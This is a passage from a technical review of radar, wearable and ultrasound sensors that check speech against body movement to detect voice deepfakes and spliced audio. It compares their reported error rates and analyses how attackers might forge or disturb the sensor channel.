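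Changing one word hardly affects such an average. Suppose a ten-second recording has a correlation of 0.49, and someone replaces half a second of it with a word that doesn't correlate with the radar signal. If every moment counts equally, the correlation falls to about 0.47. A slight turn of the head could easily cause the same change. When Han and colleagues tested edited recordings, the correlation fell sharply if they deleted a whole sentence, but barely changed if they edited single words or replaced a sentence with one of similar rhythm and loudness.

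VoxAnchor's networks instead learn which features of the two signals go together, using a contrastive loss. Each training step uses a batch of audio segments and the radar segments recorded at the same moments. The networks turn each segment into a list of numbers. The loss is low when each audio segment's list is much more similar to its own radar segment's list than to any other radar segment's list in the batch, and when the same holds in the other direction. Features common to all speech don't help match the segments, so the networks have to learn more specific ones.

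Removing the contrastive loss raised the equal error rate (EER) from 1.7% to 48.4%, which is almost the same as guessing. Removing cross-modal attention raised it to 18.7%, and removing the part of the training that deals with timing raised it only to 3.8%.

The contrastive method can also be trained without fake speech, since any genuine radar trace paired with genuine audio that doesn't match it serves as a negative example. Unlike an audio-only detector, VoxAnchor shouldn't need retraining for each new generator, because a more realistic synthetic voice still doesn't move the speaker's throat.

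### Results at 25 centimetres

Twenty-one volunteers, 12 men and 9 women, read four standard passages in English and Chinese. A radar and a clip-on microphone stood on the same support, 25 centimetres in front of them. Han and colleagues trained the system on 80% of the utterances and tested it on the rest. The overall equal error rate of 1.7% comes from comparing matched pairs of sound and throat trace with random pairs from unrelated speech. A forger who changes one word leaves a much smaller mismatch, so the results for edited recordings are more informative.

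The researchers made the edited recordings by deleting sentences and words from the test recordings or replacing them with others of similar length, taken from the same speaker or a different one. They made 300 examples of each of the six kinds of edit. The table gives the EERs for single-word edits. The first three detectors use only audio, and the fourth compares the audio with a transcript of the speaker's lip movements on video.

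| Detector | Word deleted | Word from another speaker | Word from the same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 17.3% | 23.8% | 34.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with a simple classifier | 14.3% | 21.0% | 35.6% |
| W2V-BERT2 | 13.1% | 18.8% | 32.7% |
| Audio-video mismatch | 10.9% | 12.1% | 18.7% |
| VoxAnchor | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

VoxAnchor did slightly better on whole sentences, with EERs of 2.7% to 4.1%. The audio-only detectors did worst when the new word came from the same speaker, since the voice then matches on both sides of the cut. Using the same speaker made little difference to VoxAnchor's results.

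All the volunteers read the same four passages, so the training data probably included most of the test sentences, spoken by other people. A test across languages removes much of this concern. When the system was trained on one language and tested on the other, its EERs for single-word edits were between 3.1% and 6.1%. In three further tests, each with four people who weren't in the training data, the system worked about as well as it did on people who were. But all of this was read speech, so the evaluation doesn't cover how people hesitate, laugh and turn away when they talk freely.

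The researchers also played recorded speech and synthetic speech from OpenAI's text-to-speech service through a loudspeaker placed where the person speaking would normally be. VoxAnchor accepted fewer than 5% of the recordings at each of three volumes and almost none of the synthetic clips, while accepting more than 97% of genuine speech. Unlike the radar trace from a throat, the trace from the loudspeaker contained the high frequencies of the original audio.

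The paper didn't test digital injection. It argues that if software feeds in fake audio while nobody speaks, the mismatch will be obvious because the radar will measure no throat vibration. That is reasonable, but if someone is talking while the software replaces their words, the system has to detect that the throat vibrations don't match the words in the audio, as it did in the editing tests.

An EER of 3% to 5% may be too high for searching long recordings. Ten minutes of speech contains 2,000 segments of 300 milliseconds. If 3% of genuine segments fail the check, the examiner gets 60 false alarms, and the one changed word may be among them. Voting across a sentence would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss a single changed word because most of the segments are genuine. VoxAnchor is better suited to disputes in which the word in question is already known.

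### Distance, angle, noise and movement

VoxAnchor's accuracy depends heavily on conditions. In these tests the researchers used single-word edits and changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 cm from the radar | below 5% |
| 1 metre from the radar | above 30% |
| Up to 30 degrees to one side | 10% or less |
| 45 degrees to one side | 20.9% |
| 60 degrees to one side | 40.8% |
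| Heavy background noise | 17.3% |
| Slight head turns | 4.1% |
| Moderate movements of the upper body | 5.5% |
| Vigorous arm gestures | 22.8% |

The echo weakens with distance, less of it returns to the radar from the side, and the speaker's arms can interfere with it. Someone at a desk facing the device can meet all the requirements, but a person speaking to a smart lock from across a hallway can't. An interviewer who wanted to protect the finance director's recording would have to put a radar within half a metre of the director's neck and ask the director to keep gestures small.

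Radar doesn't pick up ordinary background noise, but a content check still needs clear audio to compare with the radar trace. In the noisiest test, the speech had only about three times the power of the noise. Han and colleagues used software to add this noise to the audio files, so the radar traces came from a quiet room. In a real railway station, people would also raise their voices and passers-by would add moving reflections, so the error rate could be higher than 17.3%.

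VoxAnchor takes about 10 milliseconds to check a segment on a powerful desktop graphics card, fast enough for live use. Consumer devices don't yet offer radar for sensing speech, although some phones contain millimetre-wave hardware.

### Are the audio-only detectors a fair comparison?

The edits in these tests join pieces of genuine speech, so detectors of synthetic speech have no traces of a generator to find. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) treats splicing detection as a separate task, that of deciding whether a clip comes from one recording or several, and notes that researchers had paid it little attention until recently.

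The comparison has some value because Han and colleagues retrained RawNet2 on their edited recordings and fitted the two larger speech models with new classifiers. But those models might do better with more suitable training. *Partially Edited Audio* (2026), a review of the field, finds that training data matters more than a detector's design. Detectors trained only on fully synthetic clips do much worse on partly edited ones, while those trained on clips with short fake insertions handle both. The table therefore shows that VoxAnchor beat three adapted detectors, but not how well the best audio-only splice detector would do.

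*Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing* (2026) points out that a cut is an ambiguous clue, because editors also join genuine material for honest reasons. A radio producer, for example, may remove a cough. Even a perfect splice detector therefore couldn't show whether an edit was meant to deceive. VoxAnchor's radar trace can't show this either, but it could help an examiner find out whether the speaker was talking during the part that was cut.

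The tests also leave out neural speech editors, which regenerate a changed word. In *PartialEdit* (2025), detectors trained on an older collection of partly fake speech struggled to detect these edits. Blending the new word smoothly into the recording shouldn't help against VoxAnchor, because the radar trace from the throat still matches the original word.

A carefully chosen replacement word might get past a radar on the throat. "Million" and "billion" have the same rhythm, and the vocal folds vibrate through nearly all of both words. If a forger changed "fifteen million" to "fifteen billion" and copied the original pitch and timing, the radar trace would fit the false version almost as well as the true one. VoxAnchor's replacement words matched the originals only in length, so its results don't cover this attack, which requires no access to the radar. Unvoiced sounds pose a similar problem.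 Han and colleagues argue that the neighbouring voiced sounds give enough context to check them, but they don't report a separate test of this.

### Whose throat is it?

A content check can also accept an impostor who speaks into the device while software converts their voice to the victim's, because the words and rhythm still match the impostor's throat movements. The converted pitch may reveal the fake, unless the impostor's pitch is already close to the victim's.

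Earlier radar systems checked the speaker's identity. *VocalPrint* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) recognised 41 people from their throat vibrations with an equal error rate of about 5%, using segments of only 20 milliseconds. *WavoID* (Liu and colleagues) combined radar with a microphone and reached an equal error rate of 1.24% with 100 people. Both papers report good results at well over a metre, where VoxAnchor's content check fails. This may be because any stretch of speech can help to identify a person, whereas a content check needs a clear trace of one particular word.

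VocalPrint's accuracy during everyday movement is uncertain. In its own tests, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on genuine users and on impostors) stayed above 96% while people combed their hair or mimed driving. Liu and colleagues got 63% when they tested VocalPrint on people who were moving, but their volunteers made different movements, such as walking and standing up, and they ran the comparison to show that their own system was better.

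Neither VocalPrint nor WavoID would notice the missing "not", since the director's throat and voice are both genuine. But their developers did test forged throats, which VoxAnchor's developers only discuss. To test VocalPrint, Li and colleagues put a small vibrating device inside a model throat with silicone skin and used it to replay the victim's voice. VocalPrint accepted 1.5% of 200 attempts, helped by a check for the small body movements that a model doesn't make. When they stuck the device to a living person's throat, VocalPrint accepted 4.5% of attempts. WavoID accepted fewer than 1% of attacks that combined a forged throat with a replayed, imitated or computer-altered voice, although these attacks targeted only five users.

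Those figures come from systems that compare each throat with a stored profile of its owner. VoxAnchor has no such profile and checks only that the throat's movement matches the sound, so an attacker could try to drive a forged throat with the same fake speech that the microphone picks up. Han and colleagues consider this technically difficult because the movement has to be precise and closely timed. A device that played the speech would probably produce high frequencies that identify it as a loudspeaker. To avoid that, the attacker would need to know how a real throat would have moved, and Lenz and colleagues have published a calculation that estimates this from a recording of speech.

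## What do sensors worn on the head or body add?

VoxAnchor's throat radar becomes unreliable when the speaker leans back or turns away. A motion sensor in glasses, an earphone or a helmet strap moves with the speaker. It also touches the skin, so speech vibrations reach it without passing through air.

### Vibration through bone and skin

How much sound energy passes from one material into another depends on their acoustic impedances, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂. A material's impedance is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. When a wave meets a boundary head-on, the share that crosses is

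*T* = 4*Z*₁*Z*₂ / (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)².

*F2Key* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists acoustic impedances of about 400 for air, 1.34 million for fat, 1.71 million for muscle and 7.8 million for bone, in kilograms per square metre per second. These values imply that 59% of sound energy crosses from muscle into bone, but only about 0.1% crosses from air into fat. These percentages are at best a rough guide for a voice, because the wavelengths at the pitch of speech are much longer than a head. Still, the contrast helps explain why a worn sensor picks up its wearer strongly and other people hardly at all.

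In *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017) tested whether sound travelling through air affects an accelerometer, which measures movement, by aiming white noise straight at it. Noise at 90 decibels had no effect from more than 30 centimetres away, and noise at 70 and 82 decibels had none from more than 5 centimetres away.

The vibration weakens inside the head. In *MandiPass* (2021), Liu, Song and colleagues taped sensors to a volunteer who hummed. The signal was 28% as strong at the jaw as at the throat, and 20% as strong at the ear.

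A worn sensor can also pick up slower movements, such as those of the jaw. The jaw drops and rises with nearly every syllable, a few times a second, and it keeps moving during an "s", when the vocal folds are still. Almost nobody has published measurements of their jaw movements, whereas recordings of people's voices are easy to find online.

### Matching a command to a body

Feng and colleagues' system, VAuth, was the first to check a voice command against the vibration of its owner's body. It uses an accelerometer about 8 millimetres long in glasses, an earbud or a necklace. When a voice assistant receives "open the garage", the software compares the two signals in stages:

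- It removes everything below 100 hertz from the accelerometer signal, including walking and breathing, and lines the two signals up in time.
- It deletes every part of the microphone recording during which the body wasn't vibrating. If the wearer was silent, no command remains.
- It splits the rest into segments and looks for the pulses of the vocal folds. It drops a segment if the pulses last less than 20 milliseconds, if their rate is outside the range of human pitch, or if their spacing differs by more than 25% between the two signals.
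- It correlates the segments that are left, and a classifier decides whether they match.

Checking each segment stops an attacker from adding a command to something the owner really said and relying on the genuine part to raise the average. Longer commands are also less likely to match by accident. Suppose that *n* segments of unrelated speech have an average similarity of μ, and VAuth requires an average above θ. If the segments are independent, the chance of a false match is at most

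exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²).

With θ at 0.4 and μ at 0.1, that is 17% for ten segments and 0.5% for thirty. Neighbouring sounds from one voice aren't fully independent, so the real figure may fall more slowly as segments are added.

Eighteen people each spoke 30 commands with the sensor in each of the three positions, once standing and once jogging. VAuth accepted more than 97% of the commands on average. When Feng and colleagues paired the vibration of one command with the sound of another from the same person, VAuth accepted 0.09% of the pairs. It accepted fewer commands from two people when they wore the necklace, because they spoke quietly, but it accepted more when they jogged and raised their voices.

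VAuth matches speech to the wearer's vibration so strictly that it might reject an honest caller on a phone line. Feng and colleagues rebuilt commands from the features that speech recognisers use, and 99% of the rebuilt versions failed to match the vibration, even though some were easy to understand. This strictness stops an attack that disguises commands as noise, but neural codecs and noise-removal software also rebuild the waveform, so they might cause the same mismatch.

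### Recognising the wearer

MandiPass uses an earphone's motion sensor to recognise people by their jawbones. The wearer hums "emm" for about a fifth of a second. Liu and colleagues model the jaw as a weight held between springs:

*F* = *m* · *x*″ + *c* · *x*′ + *k* · *x*,

where *F* is the push from the throat, *x* is the jaw's displacement, *m* is its mass, and *c* and *k* are the damping and stiffness of the tissue around it. The last three differ between people, so the same push produces a different vibration in each. A neural network turns the readings into a list of 512 numbers and compares it with one that the user stored earlier.

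The equal error rate (EER) was 1.28% among 34 people. Each person's test used a network trained on the other 33, so a new user only has to provide a hum. Volunteers who had watched a victim and copied their hum got in 1.3% of the time.

An ordinary earphone sensor can't easily do VAuth's job, because VAuth needs a sensor that can follow vibrations up to at least 4,000 hertz. MandiPass takes about 350 readings a second, so it can follow vibrations only up to 175 hertz, which is below the pitch of many women's voices.

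Other earphones can recognise a wearer who is silent. Help Net Security's *Earbud sensors can authenticate users by their heartbeat, study finds* describes AccLock, which recognises people by the tiny movement each heartbeat causes in the ear.

### A helmet that measures the mouth

In *Beyond the Voice*, Ineza, Ullah and colleagues (2025) at Texas Tech University put sensors closer to the mouth. They attached three to the straps of a tactical helmet: one under the chin, one on the upper left jaw and one on the lower right. Each took about 100 readings a second.

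Ineza and colleagues recruited 43 people aged 18 to 44, of whom 32 held a 15-minute conversation while seated. Eleven talked while walking along a hallway and eleven while climbing stairs. Everyone did each activity twice, at least a day apart. They trained a separate classifier for each person on the first session and tested it on the second, in windows of 2.5 seconds. They compared a neural network that follows changes over time with a simpler classifier. The table gives the median EER across users.

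| Activity | Network, all sensors | Network, chin only | Simpler classifier, all sensors | Simpler classifier, chin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seated | 1% | 0% | 8% | 17% |
| Walking on the flat | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Climbing stairs | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The network's median was never above 1%, even with a single sensor on the jaw or chin. The network performed similarly on native and non-native speakers of English, but the simpler classifier did clearly worse on non-native speakers. The simpler classifier improved when people walked, probably because their gait helped to identify them.

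The system failed for three of the 32 seated users, whose EERs were above 30%. The median doesn't reflect these failures, but they bring the average EER to at least 2.8%. All three were non-native speakers, but many other non-native speakers had very low error rates, so the cause could be the fit of the helmet or a habit of speech.

Ineza and colleagues propose that the system warn the listener rather than cut off the call. A ten-minute call has 240 windows, so a user with a 1% error rate would set off two or three false warnings, and a user with a 30% error rate would set off 72.

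The helmet may also be identifying users by more than their speech. A motionless accelerometer registers gravity, divided among its three axes according to its tilt. In the first trials, the average readings alone separated the users, and those averages depend largely on how the strap lies against the face. Ineza and colleagues count the shape of the face as part of the signal, and it does help to identify people. But they report no test with a silent wearer, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from talking.

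### Copying a jaw from video

Someone who has cloned an executive's voice can probably find video of that executive too. Ineza and colleagues tested whether the video would be enough to forge the helmet's readings. Software tracked the three points on the face where the sensors would sit and estimated their depth, which an ordinary camera doesn't record. From a point's position *p* in three successive frames, its acceleration is

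*a* = (*p*(next) − 2*p*(now) + *p*(previous)) / Δ*t*²,

where Δ*t* is the time between frames.

They forged readings for five randomly chosen users from video at 60, 30 and 15 frames a second, each at 1080p and 720p. Both classifiers rejected all of the hundreds of forged windows.

Ineza and colleagues suggest that the video lacked depth and fine detail and that the formula magnified small errors. If the software misplaces a point by a tenth of a millimetre in one frame, the acceleration is wrong by 0.72 metres per second squared at 60 frames a second. At 15 frames a second the error is only 0.045, but video at that rate can't capture movements faster than 7.5 cycles a second.

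A simpler possible explanation is that the forged readings lacked gravity. The formula gives only the acceleration of the face, while a real sensor's readings also include gravity, so the classifier could distinguish the two however good the video was. An attacker could add gravity by guessing the tilt of each strap. The 0% therefore shows that this attack failed, but it is weak evidence that a better attack using the same video would also fail.

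Five users is also a small sample. If the researchers picked them at random from the 32 seated participants, there was a 59% chance that they picked none of the three users whom the system recognised badly.

### The right jaw and the wrong words

Suppose the finance director wears the helmet on a video call and says, "I'll look at the invoice tomorrow." Malicious software on the director's laptop replaces the outgoing sound with a cloned voice saying, "Please release the payment before noon." None of the three systems would detect the substitution, because none compares the director's movement with the outgoing sound. The helmet would confirm that the director's jaw is moving, MandiPass would have accepted the director's hum before the call, and AccLock would recognise the director's heartbeat throughout.

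VAuth would very probably detect the substitution, since the pulses in the fake sentence wouldn't line up with the vibration of the real one. Its 0.09% false match rate comes from a nearly identical test that used a different genuine command in place of the cloned sentence. But VAuth can't identify its wearer. If a thief puts on the director's glasses and speaks, the sound and vibration will match. Feng and colleagues assume that owners keep the device to themselves.

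Ineza and colleagues plan to add a check that the movement matches the words. Their current design deliberately omits this check so that it can recognise people whatever they say.

### Ultrasound across the face

F2Key tries to do both jobs with ordinary headphones. Small spacers lift one edge of the ear pad, and the headphone speaker sends chirps of 15,000 to 20,000 hertz through the gap, 40 times a second. The chirps travel across the face to a boom microphone on the other side, and mouth and chin movements alter them on the way. A neural network trained on the owner predicts the spectrogram of the speech from these changes, and a second network compares the prediction with what the microphone recorded.

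Duan and colleagues tested F2Key with 26 people and measured an equal error rate (EER) of 2.7%. F2Key stopped 99.9% of replays and 96.4% of attempts by people who mimicked the owner's voice and face. It also stopped 95.3% of hybrid attacks, in which someone wore the headphones and silently mouthed a sentence while a loudspeaker played a recording of the owner saying it. F2Key did worst against identical twins. When one twin spoke aloud and the other wore the headphones and mouthed along, the attack worked 24.5% of the time.

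The owner wasn't wearing the headphones in any of these attacks. Duan and colleagues trained the second network to reject sound that doesn't match the owner's movements, so F2Key should catch a fake sentence laid over the director's real one. They don't report a separate test of this, and they left out synthetic speech because they consider a recording of the real voice harder to stop.

Aegis, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Exploring Acoustic Reverse Nonlinearity Against Speech Forgery in Real-time Voice Applications*, describe, needs only the speaker's phone, held a few centimetres from the mouth. The phone emits a tone that glides between 19,000 and 21,000 hertz and carries a code, such as the time. Its microphone isn't perfectly linear, so for a voice *V* and a tone *U* it records a little of the square of their sum:

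*V* + *U* + *A*(*V* + *U*)².

Expanding the square gives a term 2*AVU, which adds faint copies of the voice above and below the tone in frequency. A 200-hertz pitch and a 20,000-hertz tone produce copies at 19,800 and 20,200 hertz. The echo from the moving mouth falls in the same band. Anyone who edits the speech later has to make matching changes to the ultrasound, and a cut also breaks the smooth glide of the tone.

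In tests with 28 people and five phones, Aegis classified 99.5% of clips correctly on average. Accuracy was 98.9% against the hardest attack, which combined a replayed voice with a person imitating the mouth movements. Without the echo, accuracy against replay was only 28.8%, because a loudspeaker also leaves copies of the voice around the tone. Like VoxAnchor, Aegis doesn't depend on traces of a particular generator. When Gao and colleagues trained it without any AI-generated speech, it still reached about 99% on four kinds of AI forgery.

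Aegis works only if the recording keeps the ultrasound, which ordinary phone lines and many compressed formats remove. Gao and colleagues propose that users treat any recording without ultrasound as invalid, but a speaker could then disown a genuine recording that someone had compressed. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer phone system for live calls, which also measures facial movement with ultrasound and uses a watermark to tie the speech to that movement.

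### Who would wear one?

The systems differ in how much they require of a user before the first call.

| System | Recognises the person | Checks sound against movement | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAuth | No | Yes | None |
| MandiPass | Yes | No | A short hum |
| AccLock | Yes | No | About 6 minutes, sitting still |
| Mouth-motion helmet | Yes | No | A 15-minute conversation |
| F2Key | Yes | Yes | About 18 minutes of set sentences |
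| Aegis | No | Yes | None described |

A system can learn to recognise its wearer from a short enrolment. *Voice in Ear* (2021) describes EarPrint, which uses sound conducted from the throat to both ear canals and reached an EER of 3.64% after 75 seconds of enrolment. Even with 18 minutes of enrolment, F2Key had limited reliability in everyday conditions. It accepted about 95% of the owner's sentences after people took the headphones off and put them back on, but 72% when someone was talking nearby.

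Feng and colleagues surveyed 952 Americans who had used voice assistants, and 70% said they would wear VAuth in at least one form. Earbuds were the most popular at 48%, followed by glasses at 38% and a necklace at 35%. Among people who already wore earbuds every day, 71% liked the earbud option. Respondents had just read about possible attacks, so these figures probably overstate how many would wear a sensor for months. In an earlier survey by F2Key's developers, about 70% found its headphones comfortable.

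Wearers also give up some privacy. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) lists eavesdropping through motion sensors as a new threat from ear-worn devices. Ineza and colleagues describe earlier research that used the motion sensors in virtual-reality headsets, without a microphone, to work out who was speaking and some of what they said.

Of these devices, the helmet seems least suited to an office. Ineza and colleagues suggest it for soldiers, firefighters, pilots and industrial workers, who already wear headgear. The neural network would need only a single sensor under the chin, which could fit on a helmet's chin strap, though an air traffic controller's headset has no place for it. Ineza and colleagues think executives might accept a discreet strap or an adhesive patch for large payments, but they haven't studied comfort or long-term wear. A company could require its finance director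 to put on a patch before approving a transfer, but a bank can hardly ask every customer who phones to do the same.

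## How could an attacker defeat a second channel?

Suppose a company puts a sensor patch on its finance director, and software compares the patch's readings with the sound of every call. A fraudster with a cloned voice now has to forge both signals and make them agree from moment to moment. This is the main argument for a second channel, and it's a good one. But the sensor adds less if both checks miss the same fakes, or if the attacker can avoid one of them.

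### How the errors combine

Suppose, for illustration, that an audio detector misses 20% of fakes, a sensor check misses 5%, and a call has to pass both. If the two fail independently, 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, of fakes get through.

That 1% is an average over all fakes, most of which the audio detector stops. An attacker who has already tuned a clip to pass the audio detector only has to beat the sensor, and succeeds 5% of the time. The sensor therefore needs to be strong on its own, even when the combined figure is low.

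Genuine callers must also pass both checks. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of them, again independently, the two together reject 1 − 0.98², or nearly 4%. A call centre with 99,900 genuine calls would reject about 3,960 of them, compared with about 2,000 under a single check.

Independence is doubtful in any case. If the checks miss shares *a* and *b* of fakes, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

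P(both miss) = *ab* + ρ · √[*a*(1 − *a*) · *b*(1 − *b*)].

If the correlation ρ between the sensor's misses and the detector's misses is only 0.2, the share of fakes that get past both rises from 1% to 2.7%. The share reaches its maximum of 5% if every fake that beats the sensor also beats the detector.

Two channels can fail together if they depend on the same input. VoxAnchor, the throat radar system, also needs clear audio, so a noisy recording can weaken both it and an audio-only detector. Sound can also interfere with motion sensors, and Trippel, Weisse and colleagues studied how an attacker could use it to make a common type of accelerometer output chosen values. VAuth's accelerometer largely resisted white noise, but white noise spreads its energy over all frequencies, so that test is weak evidence that the sensor would resist a sound designed for it. If such a sound worked on a worn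 sensor, an attacker could use one loudspeaker to attack both channels.

A 5% miss rate can also mean two different things. Every attempt may have a one in twenty chance of success, in which case ten independent attempts give the attacker a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Or the researchers may have tried twenty methods, one of which always works, and an attacker who finds that method needs only one attempt.

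### Five routes past the sensor

The last column of the table lists tests on speech systems that earlier sections described.

| Route | What the attacker does | Tests on speech systems |
|---|---|---|
| Forge the physical signal | Gives the sensor a false movement or echo to measure | Vibrating devices on throats, mouthed words, jaw movements calculated from video |
| Disturb the sensor | Adds interference so that it misreads what is there | White noise aimed at an accelerometer |
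| Replace both streams | Substitutes a sound file and a sensor file that already agree | None |
| Compromise the device | Changes the data or the verdict in software | None |
| Force a fallback | Makes the sensor unusable, so that the system relies on audio | None |

An attacker can disturb a sensor with radio waves or lasers as well as sound. In *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, Yan, Shin and colleagues review experiments with all three, including some that controlled a sensor's output. For radio sensors, the best evidence comes from cars and from Wi-Fi systems that recognise what people are doing.

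### False echoes

VoxAnchor's radar is a chip sold for use in cars, and researchers have been attacking car radars for years. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) demonstrates wireless attacks on radars that work at 76 to 78 gigahertz, a range that includes VoxAnchor's 77. The attacks made the radars detect moving objects that didn't exist, at angles the attackers chose, and used noise to hide real objects. Such attacks don't always require expensive equipment. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that falsified distances with a replica radar chip and a microcontroller board.

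Many of these attacks depend on knowing the radar's waveform. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), the attackers know how steeply the chirps rise in frequency and how many the radar sends in a group. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) considers such knowledge unlikely in the real world and examines how an attacker could identify the signal instead. Learning the waveform seems easier for a mass-market smart lock, since anyone could buy one and measure its chirps.

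Faking a throat on radar is much harder than faking a car. A phantom car can make a driverless vehicle brake even if it appears some distance from where the attacker intended, but a phantom throat has to move by the right number of micrometres at the right moment. Han and colleagues, who built VoxAnchor, add that speech, unlike a heartbeat, doesn't repeat at regular intervals. They consider radio injection, mechanical actuators and jointly synthesised audio and radar signals technically demanding, but they tested none of them. Their argument is convincing for a casual fraudster but less so for someone after a large payment, who needs only enough accuracy to cross the system's threshold.

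### Interference with Wi-Fi sensing

An attacker may not need to forge a whole movement if a small disturbance can make the software misclassify a real one. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested this on five kinds of neural network that recognise people's activities or identities from Wi-Fi signals. They used four public datasets, two recorded in a laboratory (NTU-Fi) and two in homes and offices (CSI-Bench). The attacker knew the network's parameters and added a calculated disturbance δ to the channel measurements *x*. Its strength is the signal-to-noise ratio,

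SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖*x*‖² / ‖δ‖²) decibels,

and ranged from 40 decibels, a ten-thousandth of the signal's energy, to 5 decibels, about a third of it.

With no other limits, the attacker can alter one frequency at one instant without affecting neighbouring frequencies or moments, which a real radio signal can't do. The researchers therefore repeated the attacks with each disturbance spread over neighbouring frequencies, moments and antennas. They also tried two defences. Adversarial training includes attacked examples in the network's training data. Randomised smoothing repeatedly adds random noise to the input and takes the network's most common answer. The table gives averages across the networks, and the first two columns also average over the four strengths.

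| Task | Attacks that worked, no physical limits | Attacks that worked, with limits | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% | 36.3% | 28.6% |
| Activity, CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% | 9.0% | 22.5% |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 8.2% | 7.0% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

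Physical limits cut the attacks' success rate on activities by half or more, so earlier work that ignored these limits probably overstated the danger. The limits also made attacks slower to compute. Against one network, the time per sample rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds, and the success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%.

An attacker who can't predict the next movement needs a disturbance that works on any movement. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes calculated such disturbances in advance at 10 decibels. Even with the physical limits in place, the disturbances worked on 30% of activity samples from the laboratory and 21% of those from homes and offices.

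The identity results could make a voice login check that compares speech with movement look safer than it is, because the attacks on identity had to meet a stricter condition. They succeeded only if the network identified someone as a particular wrong person, while an attack on activity recognition succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer. A check that compares speech with movement has only two answers, "match" and "no match", so any error on a fake means accepting it.

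The defences did poorly on activities partly because the test was severe. The researchers trained both against disturbances with a hundredth of the signal's energy but tested them against disturbances with a tenth. They also added every disturbance to stored data, after the receiver had measured the channel, so the physical limits only approximate what an attacker could do by radio.

*Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a radio attack from earlier work, in which a transmitter slightly altered the reference symbols that a Wi-Fi receiver uses to measure the channel. The receiver's software then misclassified what people were doing, while ordinary communication continued.

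### Detecting the interference

Shahriar and colleagues try to detect a disturbance instead of making the network immune to it. Their system, NoiFi, relies on the fact that a calculated disturbance works only if its parts stay in the right places. NoiFi first uses a neural network to estimate the clean signal, and subtracts this from the measurement to leave the noise. It makes *N* shuffled copies of the noise, five by default, and passes the original and the copies through the layers that the classifier uses to extract features. The alarm score is the average distance between them,

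α = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ ‖τ − τᵢ‖,

where τ is the list of features for the original noise and τᵢ is the list for a shuffled copy. Shuffling changes ordinary noise very little, so α stays low, whereas it destroys the pattern in a calculated disturbance and α is high.

The researchers tested NoiFi on human activities and on the movements of a robot arm, using 100 disturbances from each of four attack methods. With a threshold that flagged under 1% of harmless samples, it caught 84% to 100% of the disturbances in 14 of the 16 tests. In the other two, which both used the simplest attack method on human activities, it caught 45%.

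Shahriar and colleagues attribute the low figure to the weakness of that method. But when the attacker knew the classifier, the method still fooled it 72% of the time. If 72 of 100 disturbances fooled the classifier and NoiFi caught 45 of the same 100, at least 27 fooled the classifier without being caught.

The harmless samples in the main test also suited NoiFi unusually well, because the researchers made them by shuffling the attackers' disturbances, which is close to what NoiFi does. A separate test against one attack method is better evidence that the idea works. It used more realistic noise, including short bursts, and the AUROC was still 0.979.

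They also tested an attacker who knew how NoiFi worked and tried to keep α low. The more weight the attack gave to avoiding detection, the less often it fooled the classifier, and NoiFi still detected nearly all the attacks that did. The detector described earlier, which checks for tampering with AASIST, imposed a similar trade-off.

The evaluation leaves out attackers who can only query the system. Shahriar and colleagues argue that such attacks are too slow for live Wi-Fi sensing, since one took 2,500 queries and 242 milliseconds per sample and another took 8,040 queries and 37 seconds. Those delays rule out calculating a new disturbance while someone is moving, but an attacker could spend weeks preparing one beforehand on an identical device.

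None of these experiments involved a speech check. Nobody knows whether this kind of disturbance could make WSVA, the Wi-Fi system that matches mouth movements to words, accept a recording.

### What a signature cannot show

VoxAnchor's developers assume that an attacker can't tamper with the radar or the software that processes its data. Han and colleagues call this trusted-sensor assumption standard for systems that check speech as they record it, because someone who controls the hardware can get around any sensor. That's true, but VoxAnchor's published error rates therefore apply only if nobody has tampered with the radar or its software.

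A digital signature doesn't remove the assumption. To sign a recording, a device calculates a short digest of the data and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the result. Changing even one audio sample changes the digest, so the check fails. The signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the device signed it, but not how the data got into the device. If someone plays a cloned voice to a recorder that signs its files, the recording will have a valid signature. Malicious software can get the same result without playing any sound, by replacing the audio before the device signs it.

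If the sensor chip or a sealed part of the device signs the sensor's readings, an infected app can't replace them unnoticed. VoxAnchor's design provides some of this protection by processing the raw radar data on the device and releasing only a token tied to the session. Signing doesn't stop an attacker who sends the sensor a false echo, because the chip will sign that reading too.

Someone who can replace both streams doesn't have to forge the radar trace, because any genuine session supplies a sound recording and a radar trace that agree. An impostor could speak the payment request in front of a similar radar and convert the sound to the director's voice. Han and colleagues consider such matched pairs a general limitation of systems with several sensors and leave them out of scope. But they argue that VoxAnchor would detect reordered parts of a single session, because its overlapping windows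 would catch mismatches at the joins.

Cutting the same stretch from both streams could be harder to notice. Suppose the director says "I did not approve the transfer" and a forger removes "not" from the sound and the radar trace at the same points. The rest of the two streams still match, so only the join could reveal the cut. The device could prevent this by signing the streams together, along with a running time count and a random number from whoever requested the recording. A replayed pair would then contain the wrong random number, and a shortened pair would have a gap in the count. The forger would have to break into the device before it signs to avoid these checks.

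### Random challenges and tight timing

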